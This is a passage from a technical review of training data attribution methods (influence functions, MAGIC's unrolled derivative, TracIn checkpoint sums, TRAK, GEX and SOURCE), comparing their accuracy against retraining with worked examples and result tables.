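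Averaging over more minibatch orders brought the reference values closer to the scores in every case, and 10 or 20 orders gave most of the gain. This supports the idea that the average response of many runs is easier to predict than the response of a single run.

Wei and colleagues also derive a formula that might extend the horizon for an unfinished model. It restores the term that Koh and Liang dropped, which depends on both the leftover gradient and the curvature of the example's own loss. Near a stationary point, restoring the term amounts to taking the training example's gradient after a Newton step on the full dataset instead of at the checkpoint. In the one-parameter model, the term corrects the sign of the prediction for deleting the 2, which then matches the sign of the measured change after 100 steps. Wei and colleagues left the term out of their experiments, so it is not known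 how much it helps in a neural network.

### Separating optimizer error from horizon error

These tests use scores from a single checkpoint, so a fall in accuracy could come from a wrong derivative or from a non-linear response. Deng and colleagues come closer to separating these two causes because their method follows the whole training run.

Using the right optimizer in the derivative helped for the larger Llama 3.2-1B, as it had for GPT-2. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the correlation was 0.665 with the AdamW derivative and 0.330 with the SGD derivative. At $6\times10^{-6}$, the correlations fell to 0.276 and 0.156. That run took 512 examples in minibatches of 8, or 64 steps. The schedule had 100 warm-up steps, so the learning rate never reached its nominal value.

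To save memory, Deng and colleagues computed the Llama scores from small random subsets of the parameters and averaged the results over ten subsets. Some of the error could come from this compression, so the results don't establish that a correct derivative can lose most of its accuracy within 64 steps. Their results on handwritten digits are easier to interpret. There, the share of the error due to the wrong optimizer grew as the learning rate fell and as the end of the run came closer, because the error from the linear approximation shrank. Optimizer corrections therefore matter most at the horizons where a score has a good chance of being accurate.

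Deng and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the horizon error without retraining. Let $\delta_t$ be the predicted change in the parameters by step $t$, and let $\hat v_{t,i}$ be AdamW's running average of the squared gradient for parameter $i$. The error that step $t$ adds to this parameter scales as

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

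Both terms contain the square of the predicted change, so an example that moves the parameters twice as far adds about four times the error. The full estimate carries these errors through the remaining steps and needs one extra Hessian-vector product at each step. In four experiments on handwritten digits, its Spearman correlation with the true size of the error across individual examples was between 0.83 and 0.89.

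This could warn a researcher, before any retraining, that some scores are unreliable. But an example with a large effect will usually also have a large absolute error, so these correlations don't show that the estimate can identify the scores with the largest errors relative to their size.

### An exact derivative through a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the approximations from the derivative altogether. Their method uses the REPLAY algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, which computes the unrolled derivative by working backwards from the end of training. For plain SGD, it starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and updates it as follows:

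$$a_T=\nabla L(q,\theta_T),\qquad a_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,a_{t+1}$$

The vector $a_t$ describes how the final query loss would respond to a small movement of the parameters at step $t$. An example $z$ in the minibatch at step $t$ moves the parameters by $-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, so that step adds

$$-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)^{\top}a_{t+1}$$

to its score. One backward pass scores every training example for a single query. For Adam, the same procedure also carries derivatives for the optimizer's running averages. To avoid storing every step, REPLAY keeps a few saved states and recomputes the others. In practice, one query costs three to five times as much as training the model.

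Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial parameters and the data order, so their scores apply to one particular run. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else unchanged, and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions by training a small set of added parameters. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions also had the right absolute size, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

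These results are strong evidence against the claim that influence scores can predict only a short period of further training. The CIFAR-10 run took 600 steps (12 passes through 50,000 images in minibatches of 1,000), and the derivative covered all of them from the random starting point. Removing 500 images at once is also a larger change than removing one.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 overstates the advantage somewhat, because the competing methods are designed to predict the average over many seeds. Fixing the seed also removes the retraining noise that lowers the LDS in ordinary tests, so 0.96 is not directly comparable with most published values.

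MAGIC also needs a smooth training recipe of the kind Engstrom and colleagues looked for. Where the recipe isn't smooth, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then cover only the data used after that point, so they leave out the start of training, when small disturbances mattered most in experiments by Kwok and colleagues.

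### When the exact derivative fails

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on much longer runs. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch. The larger model was trained on an equal mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The queries were problems that require adding first and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training data. Each score is for a block of 512 tokens.

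For a full run of the smaller model, the method broke down numerically. The norm of the backward vector grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, enough to multiply it by at least $10^{52}$ over 30,518 steps. About 45% of the scores overflowed, and the largest finite one was $5.5\times10^{30}$. More numerical precision would not have made these predictions accurate, because no deletion can change a loss by anything like $10^{30}$. A linear prediction of that size is wrong even if the derivative is exact.

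Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then limited the length of the backward vector, which kept every score finite. The LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With 12 subsets each, neither value is distinguishable from zero, but the test is too small to show that the scores are useless. A rough 95% interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.217 runs from $-0.4$ to $0.7$, which still excludes values near MAGIC's 0.96. The limit also shrinks the scores from earlier steps relative to those from later ones, so they tested a modified derivative rather than the exact one.

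The same method worked very well over short windows. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model from before, during and after the period when it learned the arithmetic task. They trained each for another 100 steps on new data and scored only the blocks used in those steps. They then repeated the window with each of 48 random subsets removed in turn, where each subset contained 1% of the blocks.

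| Starting step | Test problems solved at the start, out of 200 | Median LDS over eight queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 | 0.991 |
| 2,114 | 17 | 0.863 |
| 2,718 | 89 | 0.992 |
| 4,530 | 174 | 0.991 |

The lowest value came from the window where the skill first appeared. This fits the idea that a changing model is harder to predict, but one window is weak evidence.

Accuracy fell sharply in longer windows. For the smaller model with 256 blocks per minibatch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and $-0.08$ over 400. At the growth rate measured in the full run, the backward vector would lengthen only five- to sevenfold in 400 steps. Overflow therefore can't explain this failure, and the most likely cause is the non-linear response.

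Comparisons between batch sizes are harder to interpret because window length also varied. Windows with 512 blocks per minibatch scored 0.90–0.99 and one with 64 scored only 0.08, but the 512-block windows for this model lasted just 25 steps. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did not run a 100-step, 512-block window, which would have separated the effect of batch size from that of length. If the 64-block window used as much data as the 25-step ones, it ran for 200 steps, and its low score is about what we would expect from its length alone. A 128-block window over 100 steps scored 0.854, higher than one of the 256-block windows of the same length, so smaller minibatches were not always worse. The series from 100 to 400 steps is the best evidence for a horizon effect because its batch size stayed the same.

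They also scored blocks with a plain gradient dot product at the start of some windows. The LDS was between $-0.08$ and $0.21$ on subsets where MAGIC reached 0.57–0.99. Wei and colleagues got good short-term results with dot products, but mainly on small networks trained with SGD. Agreement was low in their tests on BERT, which they trained with AdamW. A dot product doesn't account for AdamW's rescaling of each parameter or for anything that changes within the window.

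### Why did one full run succeed and the other fail?

Length is the obvious difference, since 30,518 steps is about 50 times the 600 in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But length can't be the whole explanation, because predictions for the smaller arithmetic model already failed at 400 steps. Deletion size doesn't explain it either, because the CIFAR-10 test and the windows both removed 1% of the data with a fixed seed.

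The training recipe probably matters more. Ilyas and Engstrom chose their recipes to make training smooth. They trained their ResNet on minibatches of 1,000 images, made it 2.5 times its usual width and kept its final outputs small. Engstrom and colleagues had found that the last two changes make derivatives more reliable. The arithmetic models used a fairly ordinary AdamW recipe with a small constant inside the square root that divides each update. Without this constant, the window scores were not finite. With the constant set to $10^{-6}$, the LDS reached 0.96. With it set to $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$, a full run no longer learned arithmetic, so making training smooth can remove the ability that the researcher wants to explain.

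The models also had different starting points. Ilyas and Engstrom started from pretrained language models, and in Gemma they trained only a small set of added parameters. The arithmetic models started from random parameters, and most of their windows fell in a period of rapid learning. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones. The starting point can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, since that network was also trained from scratch, but image classification with large minibatches may be an easier case.

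The two sets of results are compatible, because even an exact derivative mispredicts the effect of a deletion when the response is not linear. Nobody has yet tested whether the model, the training recipe or the number of steps matters most. Possible tests include repeating the 400-step arithmetic window with a smoother recipe and running the CIFAR-10 recipe for tens of thousands of steps.

### Do accurate scores carry over to another run?

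Even a score that predicts retraining almost perfectly may apply only to the run it came from. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. The rankings had Spearman correlations between $-0.01$ and $0.09$, and rankings from different seeds agreed no better. The most influential 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

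Each score describes a single run, so low agreement between runs isn't a defect in the derivative, but it does limit what the scores can be used for. Someone choosing data for a future model needs scores that hold across runs, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging over seeds would produce them. With agreement this low, the averaging would take a lot of compute. If scores from any two runs have a correlation of 0.05, the average has to include 19 runs before the part they share makes up half its variance.

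Results for whole categories of data were more stable. Blocks of fully worked arithmetic examples and blocks of single arithmetic facts were about twice as common among the most influential blocks as in the data overall, and this held when the seed or settings changed. They were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so the scores show that these categories matter but not that they help on balance.

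Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested the overall benefit separately by deleting a whole category of data and training for eight passes through the rest. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Ranking the four categories of arithmetic data by the damage from deleting them gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks in a 100-step window. With only four categories, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, which makes their importance less surprising.

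## What does averaging over checkpoints repair?

Differentiating through every training step takes far more computation than scoring examples at one checkpoint, and it can still fail on a long run. Another way to take the run into account, with less computation, is to save a few checkpoints, compute a simple score at each one and add the scores. The best-known method of this kind is TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues.

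### From one training step to a checkpoint sum

Suppose each training step uses a single example. Whenever training uses $z$, the query's loss changes a little, and we can add up how much it falls at those steps:

$$\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big(L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\big)$$

Each step counts toward exactly one example's total, so the totals add up to the full drop in the query's loss during training. A positive total means that $z$ lowered the query's loss. Influence scores use the opposite sign convention.

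Computing these totals directly would mean choosing the query before training and measuring its loss after every step. Pruthi and colleagues use a first-order approximation instead. For a small step,

$$L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx L(q,\theta_t)+\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

Plain SGD moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, so the query's loss falls by about

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

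With minibatches of $b$ examples, the update averages $b$ gradients, so each example gets $1/b$ of its own dot product. The linear approximation splits into one term per example, whereas there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the examples in a minibatch. The approximation is also accurate for single steps. On handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.978.

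This version still needs the parameters at every step. To avoid that, Pruthi and colleagues assume that training uses each example once between consecutive checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant in between. They then replace the parameters at the step that used $z$ with those of the next checkpoint. With $k$ checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})$$

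Other optimizers use a different update, so the derivation would have to change, but Pruthi and colleagues expect the practical formula to keep this form.

Their appendix also recommends saving checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, with more checkpoints where it falls faster. They advise against the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, and say that checkpoints after convergence add little because the gradients are tiny. Using only the final model could give noisy results. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows much the same rule, choosing three checkpoints at large drops in validation loss.

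In practice, people often ignore this advice. Schioppa and colleagues note that many users keep only the latest checkpoint because using several adds so much overhead. A published "TracIn" result may therefore be based on a single gradient dot product rather than a sum over checkpoints.

### What the sum repairs

The derivation doesn't assume that any gradient is zero, so the sum can be used even if training hasn't reached a stationary point. The one-parameter model with examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows how much this can help. Suppose training starts at $\theta=0$, uses all four examples at every step with a very small learning rate, and stops at $\theta=1$. The table compares three predictions with the actual change in $\theta$ when we repeat the run without one example's loss and keep the same weights on the other three losses.

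| Deleted example | Sum over every step | Dot product at $\theta=1$ only | Influence function at $\theta=1$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.05$ | $0$ | $0$ | $-0.04$ |
| 2 | $-0.15$ | $-0.10$ | $-0.25$ | $-0.13$ |
| 3 | $-0.25$ | $-0.20$ | $-0.50$ | $-0.21$ |
| 6 | $-0.55$ | $-0.51$ | $-1.25$ | $-0.48$ |

The sum overstates the changes by 17–23%, while the influence function overstates the effect of the 6 by a factor of 2.6. The sum also gives the 1 some credit for pulling $\theta$ upwards early in the run, which neither score at $\theta=1$ can do. (The earlier retraining figures for the 2 and the 6, $+0.11$ and $-0.33$, were higher because averaging over three examples instead of four gives each of the others more weight.)

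Summing over checkpoints also recovers the influence of examples whose gradients have vanished. In the earlier pair of training examples, the correct-class probabilities rose from 0.6 to 0.99 and from 0.7 to 0.8. If we measure self-influence by the squared slope of the loss, the later checkpoint gives 0.0001 for the first example and 0.04 for the second. Adding the two checkpoints with equal weights gives 0.16 and 0.13, so the example that the model learned quickly now ranks higher.

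Averaging over checkpoints should help most with mislabelled data, because a network that has memorised a wrong label has almost no gradient left on it. Pruthi and colleagues tested this by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images the most plausible wrong label and training a ResNet-56 on the result. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on these training labels, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones. They ranked the images by self-influence, using last-layer gradients from every 30th epoch. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and representer points, which both rely on convergence, found fewer than half.

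The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using several checkpoints, because the methods also differ in other ways. But the checkpoints did contain different information. Among the top 10% of images, the epoch 30 checkpoint identified more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the epoch 150 checkpoint identified more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learns to identify different classes at different times.

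The learning-rate weights mattered little in this experiment. Equal weights gave similar results, even though the learning-rate schedule gave the epoch-30 checkpoint 1,000 times the weight of the epoch-270 checkpoint. A bigger risk may be that one checkpoint with unusually large gradients dominates the sum. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) includes a variant that avoids this with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradients.

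Adding checkpoints can also reduce the noise that comes from using only one. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues compared scores from a few checkpoints with the sum over every training step. One checkpoint from the middle of the run matched this sum better than the last checkpoint, and using more checkpoints improved the match. This shows that a few checkpoints can approximate the full sum, but it doesn't show that the full sum predicts the results of retraining.

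### What the sum leaves out

Unlike the unrolled derivative, TracIn has no term for how later steps shrink or enlarge the effects of earlier ones. Schioppa and colleagues point out that its estimate is therefore a plain sum, so the order of the steps does not affect it. If we change an example's weight at only one step, the sum has a single term, even though every later step then starts from different parameters.

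The earlier quadratic example shows the size of the error. The learning rate is 0.1 and the example's gradient is 1 at every step, so the sum is 0.1 times the number of steps, regardless of the curvature.

| Curvature | True effect after 10 steps | Sum after 10 steps | True effect after 100 steps | Sum after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2$ | 0.446 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 10 |
| $0.1$ | 0.956 | 1.0 | 6.34 | 10 |
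| $-0.5$ | 1.26 | 1.0 | 261 | 10 |

After 10 steps at a curvature of 0.1, the sum is nearly right because the early pushes have barely shrunk. At a curvature of 2, it is more than twice the true effect after 10 steps and 20 times too large after 100. At negative curvature, the sum is too small because the early pushes grow.

The error matters most when a run continues well after its parameters settle, because individual examples can still have large gradients then. Suppose we continue the run in the one-parameter model until the summed learning rate is 10, when $\theta$ has practically reached 3. Removing the 6 from the whole run would lower $\theta$ by 1, but the sum predicts a fall of 8.25. Following the advice to skip checkpoints after convergence therefore reduces this error as well as saving computation. The reason given in the appendix is that gradients are tiny after convergence, but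 this need not be true for every example.

As Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows how the model changes over time, while most other methods define influence by changing the training set. One defence of TracIn is therefore that it doesn't aim to estimate the effect of retraining. Pruthi and colleagues argue that keeping the training set fixed is better when the data contain duplicates. If a dataset has two copies of an example, deleting one may change almost nothing even though the two together matter a great deal, whereas TracIn gives credit to both.

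This is a good argument when the aim is to describe how the loss fell during a particular run. It doesn't help predict what would happen if a source were removed from the training data, because that depends on how much of each early effect survives. Even as a description of the run, the sum attributes each fall in loss only to the examples used at that step, although earlier examples may have made that fall possible by moving the parameters to where the step could help.

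### Can effects from different stages cancel?

Lee, Smith and colleagues also object that summing over stages can hide sign changes like the one in the dog's effect on the sparrow. If an example lowers the query's loss by 0.3 in an early stage and raises it by 0.3 in a later one, its total is zero, the same as for an example that had no effect at any stage.

Lee, Smith and colleagues accept that such a total may still reflect the expected cumulative impact. A net effect near zero is useful to someone deciding whether to keep an example for the whole run, even if it results from cancellation. But someone choosing when to use the example, or trying to explain how a skill developed, needs to know how the example's effect changed during training, which the total doesn't show.

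However, the sum gives the right net effect only if each contribution lasts equally long. Suppose later training undoes 90% of the early benefit. The early stage then lowers the final loss by only 0.03, and the example raises it by 0.27 overall, but TracIn's sum is still zero. Cancellation is therefore more serious for TracIn than for a method that tracks how effects carry over from one step to the next.

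A simple precaution is to store each checkpoint's score before adding them up, since TracIn computes these scores anyway. Tests based on self-influence can't reveal cancellation between checkpoints, because the dot product of a gradient with itself is never negative. TracIn's success at finding wrong labels, which relies on self-influence, is therefore little evidence of how it handles scores between different examples that change sign across checkpoints.

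### Four things that researchers call averaging

TracIn combines scores from several checkpoints of one training run. Researchers also average gradients and Hessians, parameters, or the scores of independently trained models, and each has a different effect.

Some methods average the gradients and Hessians over part of a run and compute one score from the averages, which isn't the same as averaging the scores. If the gradients are 1 at two checkpoints with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, the undamped scores are 1 and 10 in size, and their average is 5.5. The average curvature is 0.55, which gives a score of 1.8. Park and colleagues found a large difference on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. Their method TRAK had an LDS of 0.499 when they averaged scores over independently trained models, but 0.120 when they averaged the matrices of gradient dot products first. The difference may be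 smaller for neighbouring checkpoints of one run, whose gradients are more alike.

Averaging the parameters themselves creates a new model, and the influence score is then computed for that model. This can remove a leftover gradient from minibatch noise. If the parameter in the one-parameter model keeps jumping between 2.8 and 3.2, the average is 3, which is the minimum. Averaging doesn't help when training is unfinished. For example, the average of checkpoints at 0.5 and 1 is further from 3 than the later checkpoint is. Averaging can also produce a much worse model if the checkpoints lie in different valleys. In the earlier example with minima at $-1$ and $1$, the average of the two is 0, the top of the ridge between them.

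Averaging scores over independently trained models removes the part that depends on the random seed. Vary and colleagues model a score as a signal common to all runs plus noise that is independent between runs. If $c$ is the variance of the noise divided by that of the signal, averaging over $E$ runs gives a correlation with the expected retrained outputs of about

$$\rho_E=\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}}$$

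where $\rho_\infty$ is the value for an unlimited number of runs. The formula worked well in their tests. Usually just two runs were enough to predict the LDS of much larger averages to within 0.008.

Averaging checkpoints of a single run cannot reduce the noise as much as averaging independent runs, because the checkpoints share starting parameters and much of their training history. If the noise at any two checkpoints has a correlation of $r$, averaging $k$ of them replaces $c/E$ with $c\,(r+(1-r)/k)$, which never falls below $cr$. With $\rho_\infty=0.5$, $c=4$ and $r=0.8$, one checkpoint gives a correlation of 0.22, five checkpoints of the same run give 0.24, and five independent runs give 0.37. Vary and colleagues used both kinds of averaging for TracIn. On the question-answering dataset QNLI, they combined five checkpoints within each run and then averaged the scores over 20 runs.

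### Can checkpoints replace independent runs?

Park and colleagues tested this for TRAK, which treats the network as linear in its parameters near a checkpoint and compresses the gradients with a random projection. TRAK also multiplies by an inverse matrix built from those gradients, which plays a similar role to the inverse Hessian. Park and colleagues always averaged over 100 checkpoints of CIFAR-10 models but varied the number of independent runs, taking the last few checkpoints of each.

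| Independent runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |

Ten runs did almost as well as a hundred, with a tenth of the training compute. But the table has no results for a single run, and even its last row averages over five seeds. Extra checkpoints can therefore make a small set of runs more useful, but the table doesn't show that they make independent runs unnecessary.

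Partly trained models also worked in place of fully trained ones. With 100 independent runs and a smaller projection, the LDS was 0.100 after one epoch of training, 0.204 after five, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25, so five epochs gave about two thirds of the final value.

Averaging over checkpoints helps partly by reducing noise, not only by recording more of the training run. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed TRAK scores on untrained networks with random parameters. The scores predicted the results of retraining better than chance, and averaging over more networks improved them. A random network contains no trace of how training went, so this improvement must come from reducing noise.

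### The geometric ensemble

Someone who has only the finished model can make new checkpoints by training it a little further. Kim, Kim and Yang (2023), in *GEX*, use these in a score they call a geometric ensemble. They start from a different way of writing the classical influence function. Suppose we draw parameters $\psi$ from a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, with covariance $H^{-1}$. Then

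$$\mathbb E\Big[\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}(\psi-\hat\theta)\;\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}(\psi-\hat\theta)\Big]=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$$

Each factor on the left linearly approximates a change in loss. So, apart from its sign, the influence score measures how the losses on $z$ and $q$ change together, averaged over nearby models.

Kim and colleagues replace the linear approximations with the actual changes in loss. They also have to replace the normal distribution, because it spreads furthest in the directions where the loss is almost flat. This does no harm with linear approximations, but the actual losses can change wildly that far out. They use $M$ checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ from further training instead:

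$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(L(z,\theta_m)-L(z,\hat\theta)\big)\big(L(q,\theta_m)-L(q,\hat\theta)\big)$$

This method needs no gradients or Hessian once the checkpoints exist. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, it separated wrong from correct labels with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 99.7%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The high AUC came mainly from using the actual losses rather than from averaging. Linear approximations at the same kind of checkpoints gave an AUC of only 64.1%, while the actual losses at just four checkpoints gave 99.4%.

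The average product in the formula equals the covariance of the two losses plus the product of their average changes. When a model is still learning, further training lowers most losses, so the second term is positive for almost any pair of examples, even unrelated ones. These tests used fully trained models, so they would not show this weakness. The Bayesian influence function avoids it by using only the covariance.

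### One checkpoint or several?

Kim and colleagues also compared single and multiple checkpoints. They computed self-influence from gradient dot products at the final checkpoint, at five checkpoints from the second half of training, and at checkpoints made by further training. All three methods used random projections of the gradients, and 10% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the AUC in percent.

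| Dataset | Final checkpoint | Five training checkpoints | Checkpoints from further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 70.9 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.8 | 91.5 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 88.8 |

Averaging over several training checkpoints helped greatly on three datasets but did worse than using the final checkpoint alone on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the AUC fell from 76.1% to 72.2% for one network and from 82.4% to 75.0% for another. A plausible explanation is that these datasets have many classes and are harder to learn, so correctly labelled images also have large gradients for much of the run. Earlier checkpoints would then add signal from many difficult but correctly labelled images as well as from mislabelled ones.

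The number of checkpoints may hardly matter for choosing training data. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) varied it from 1 to 20 in a method that selects a subset of the training images. On CIFAR-100, with subsets of 10% to 50% of the data, changing the number of checkpoints kept the resulting models' average accuracy within half a percentage point for each network and subset size. The method therefore uses one checkpoint. Many different subsets can produce equally accurate models, so this test is weak evidence about whether individual scores are right.

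TracIn does less well in tests against retraining. In Park and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, TracIn averaged over 20 models had an LDS of 0.056, compared with 0.271 for TRAK with the same number of models. Zhang, Deng and colleagues object that the LDS measures what happens across many runs, so it is a poor test for methods such as TracIn, which explain a single run. The objection is weaker here, since averaging over 20 models should remove much of what is specific to one run.

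The missing curvature is a more likely cause. When Park and colleagues removed the inverse matrix from TRAK, its LDS on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.499 to 0.056, the same as TracIn's score on that dataset with 100 models. The poor results that Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues got from single-checkpoint dot products fit this explanation, but they don't show how much summing over several checkpoints in the same window would have helped.

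## Can a few checkpoints stand in for the whole training run?

A checkpoint sum covers the whole run but ignores how later steps change the effects of earlier ones. The unrolled derivative includes these changes, but computing it requires going back through every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a compromise, SOURCE (Segmented statiOnary UnRolling for Counterfactual Estimation), which estimates the unrolled derivative from a handful of checkpoints by assuming that gradients and curvature stay constant for long stretches of training.

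### From single steps to segments

SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over many possible minibatch orders, because the effect in any one run can be erratic. It divides the run into segments. Segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps and an average learning rate $\eta_\ell$. SOURCE averages the training example's gradient and the Hessian over the checkpoints saved in that segment, then uses these averages, $\bar g_\ell$ and $\bar H_\ell$, for every step in the segment.

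The step-by-step recurrence for the derivative then becomes a recurrence over segments. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the derivative of the parameters at the end of segment $\ell$, and $\Delta_0=0$, then

$$\Delta_\ell=S_\ell\,\Delta_{\ell-1}-r_\ell$$

where

$$S_\ell=\exp(-\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell),\qquad r_\ell=\big(I-\exp(-\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell)\big)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$$

The matrix $S_\ell$ carries earlier effects through segment $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the effect the segment adds. With three segments, the final derivative is $-(S_3S_2r_1+S_3r_2+r_3)$. The score is the dot product of this derivative and the query's gradient at the final parameters.

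These matrices are far too large to compute directly. SOURCE therefore replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix and approximates that with EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately and provides eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so SOURCE can work on one direction at a time.

### Two functions of curvature

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the share of an earlier effect that survives a segment is

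$$F_S(\sigma)=e^{-\eta K\sigma}$$

and the effect that the segment adds, per unit of gradient, is

$$F_r(\sigma)=\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

In directions where the curvature is high, SOURCE's $F_S$ is close to 0 and its $F_r$ is close to $1/\sigma$, so earlier effects vanish and the new effect matches the undamped influence function. In directions where the curvature is low, $F_S$ is close to 1 and $F_r$ is close to $\eta K$, the summed learning rate, so earlier effects remain and new ones add to them, as in TracIn's sum over checkpoints.

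The curvature factor in an influence function with damping $\lambda$ is $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, it has the same two limits. Between them it is too small, by at most about 23%. The table shows both functions for a segment of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which implies damping of 0.1.

| Curvature | Share of earlier effect that survives | Effect added | Influence function, damping of 0.1 | Influence function, no damping |
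|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| $0.1$ | 0.37 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
| $0.001$ | 0.99 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 1,000 |

In the flattest direction, the undamped formula predicts where the parameters would settle after many thousands of steps. A run of 100 steps covers about 1% of that distance, and damping reduces the predicted movement to about the same fraction. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine the right amount of damping, which halves when the run is twice as long.

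With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore roughly a damped influence function that uses average gradients and curvature instead of the final ones. The one-parameter model with examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows the effect of each change. Training starts at $\theta=0$ and stops at $\theta=1$, when the summed learning rate is about 0.41, so the implied damping is 2.47. The last column comes from repeating the run without one example's loss and keeping the weights on the other losses unchanged, as in the test of TracIn.

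| Deleted example | Influence function at $\theta=1$ | The same, with damping of 2.47 | SOURCE, one segment | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | $0$ | $-0.04$ | $-0.04$ |
| 2 | $-0.25$ | $-0.07$ | $-0.12$ | $-0.13$ |
| 3 | $-0.50$ | $-0.14$ | $-0.21$ | $-0.21$ |
| 6 | $-1.25$ | $-0.36$ | $-0.46$ | $-0.48$ |

Damping removes most of the exaggeration but still gives the 1 no effect, because the 1's gradient is zero at the last checkpoint. Averaging the gradients over the run recovers the effect it had earlier.

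A single segment works less well if training continues until the summed learning rate is 10, when $\theta$ is almost exactly 3. The derivative then predicts a change of $-0.75$ from deleting the 6. SOURCE with one segment gives $-0.83$, because its average includes large gradients from early steps whose effects have since disappeared. Splitting the run into two equal segments gives $-0.75$. TracIn's sum gives $-8.25$.

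### Where the approximations fail

The assumption of constant gradients and curvature is least realistic when the model is changing quickly. Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that both may change drastically when pretraining a large transformer. Dividing training into more segments would help, but each segment needs at least one checkpoint and adds computation.

SOURCE also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent. But the parameters at one step are close to those at the next, so a run that is in a flat region now will probably still be there many steps later. Suppose half of all runs settle where the curvature is 0 and half where it is 2, and the summed learning rate is 10. An early effect survives in full in the runs with zero curvature and disappears in the others, so on average 50% of it survives. Using the average curvature of 1 would instead imply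 that only 0.005% survives. Computing a score for each run and averaging the scores avoids this error, because each score uses the curvature of its own run.

The exponential is accurate only when a single step changes the existing effect by a small fraction. At very high curvature, where the true effect overshoots and grows at every step, $F_S$ is almost zero. SOURCE also misses the growth that negative curvature causes, because the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues and so can represent only effects that persist or fade along a direction.

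Optimizers other than plain SGD need further approximations. For SGD with momentum, where each update also includes a decaying sum of past gradients, SOURCE divides the learning rate by one minus the momentum coefficient. For AdamW, it treats the rescaling of each parameter as fixed within a segment. This leaves out the example's effect on AdamW's running averages, an effect that Deng and colleagues included in their derivative.

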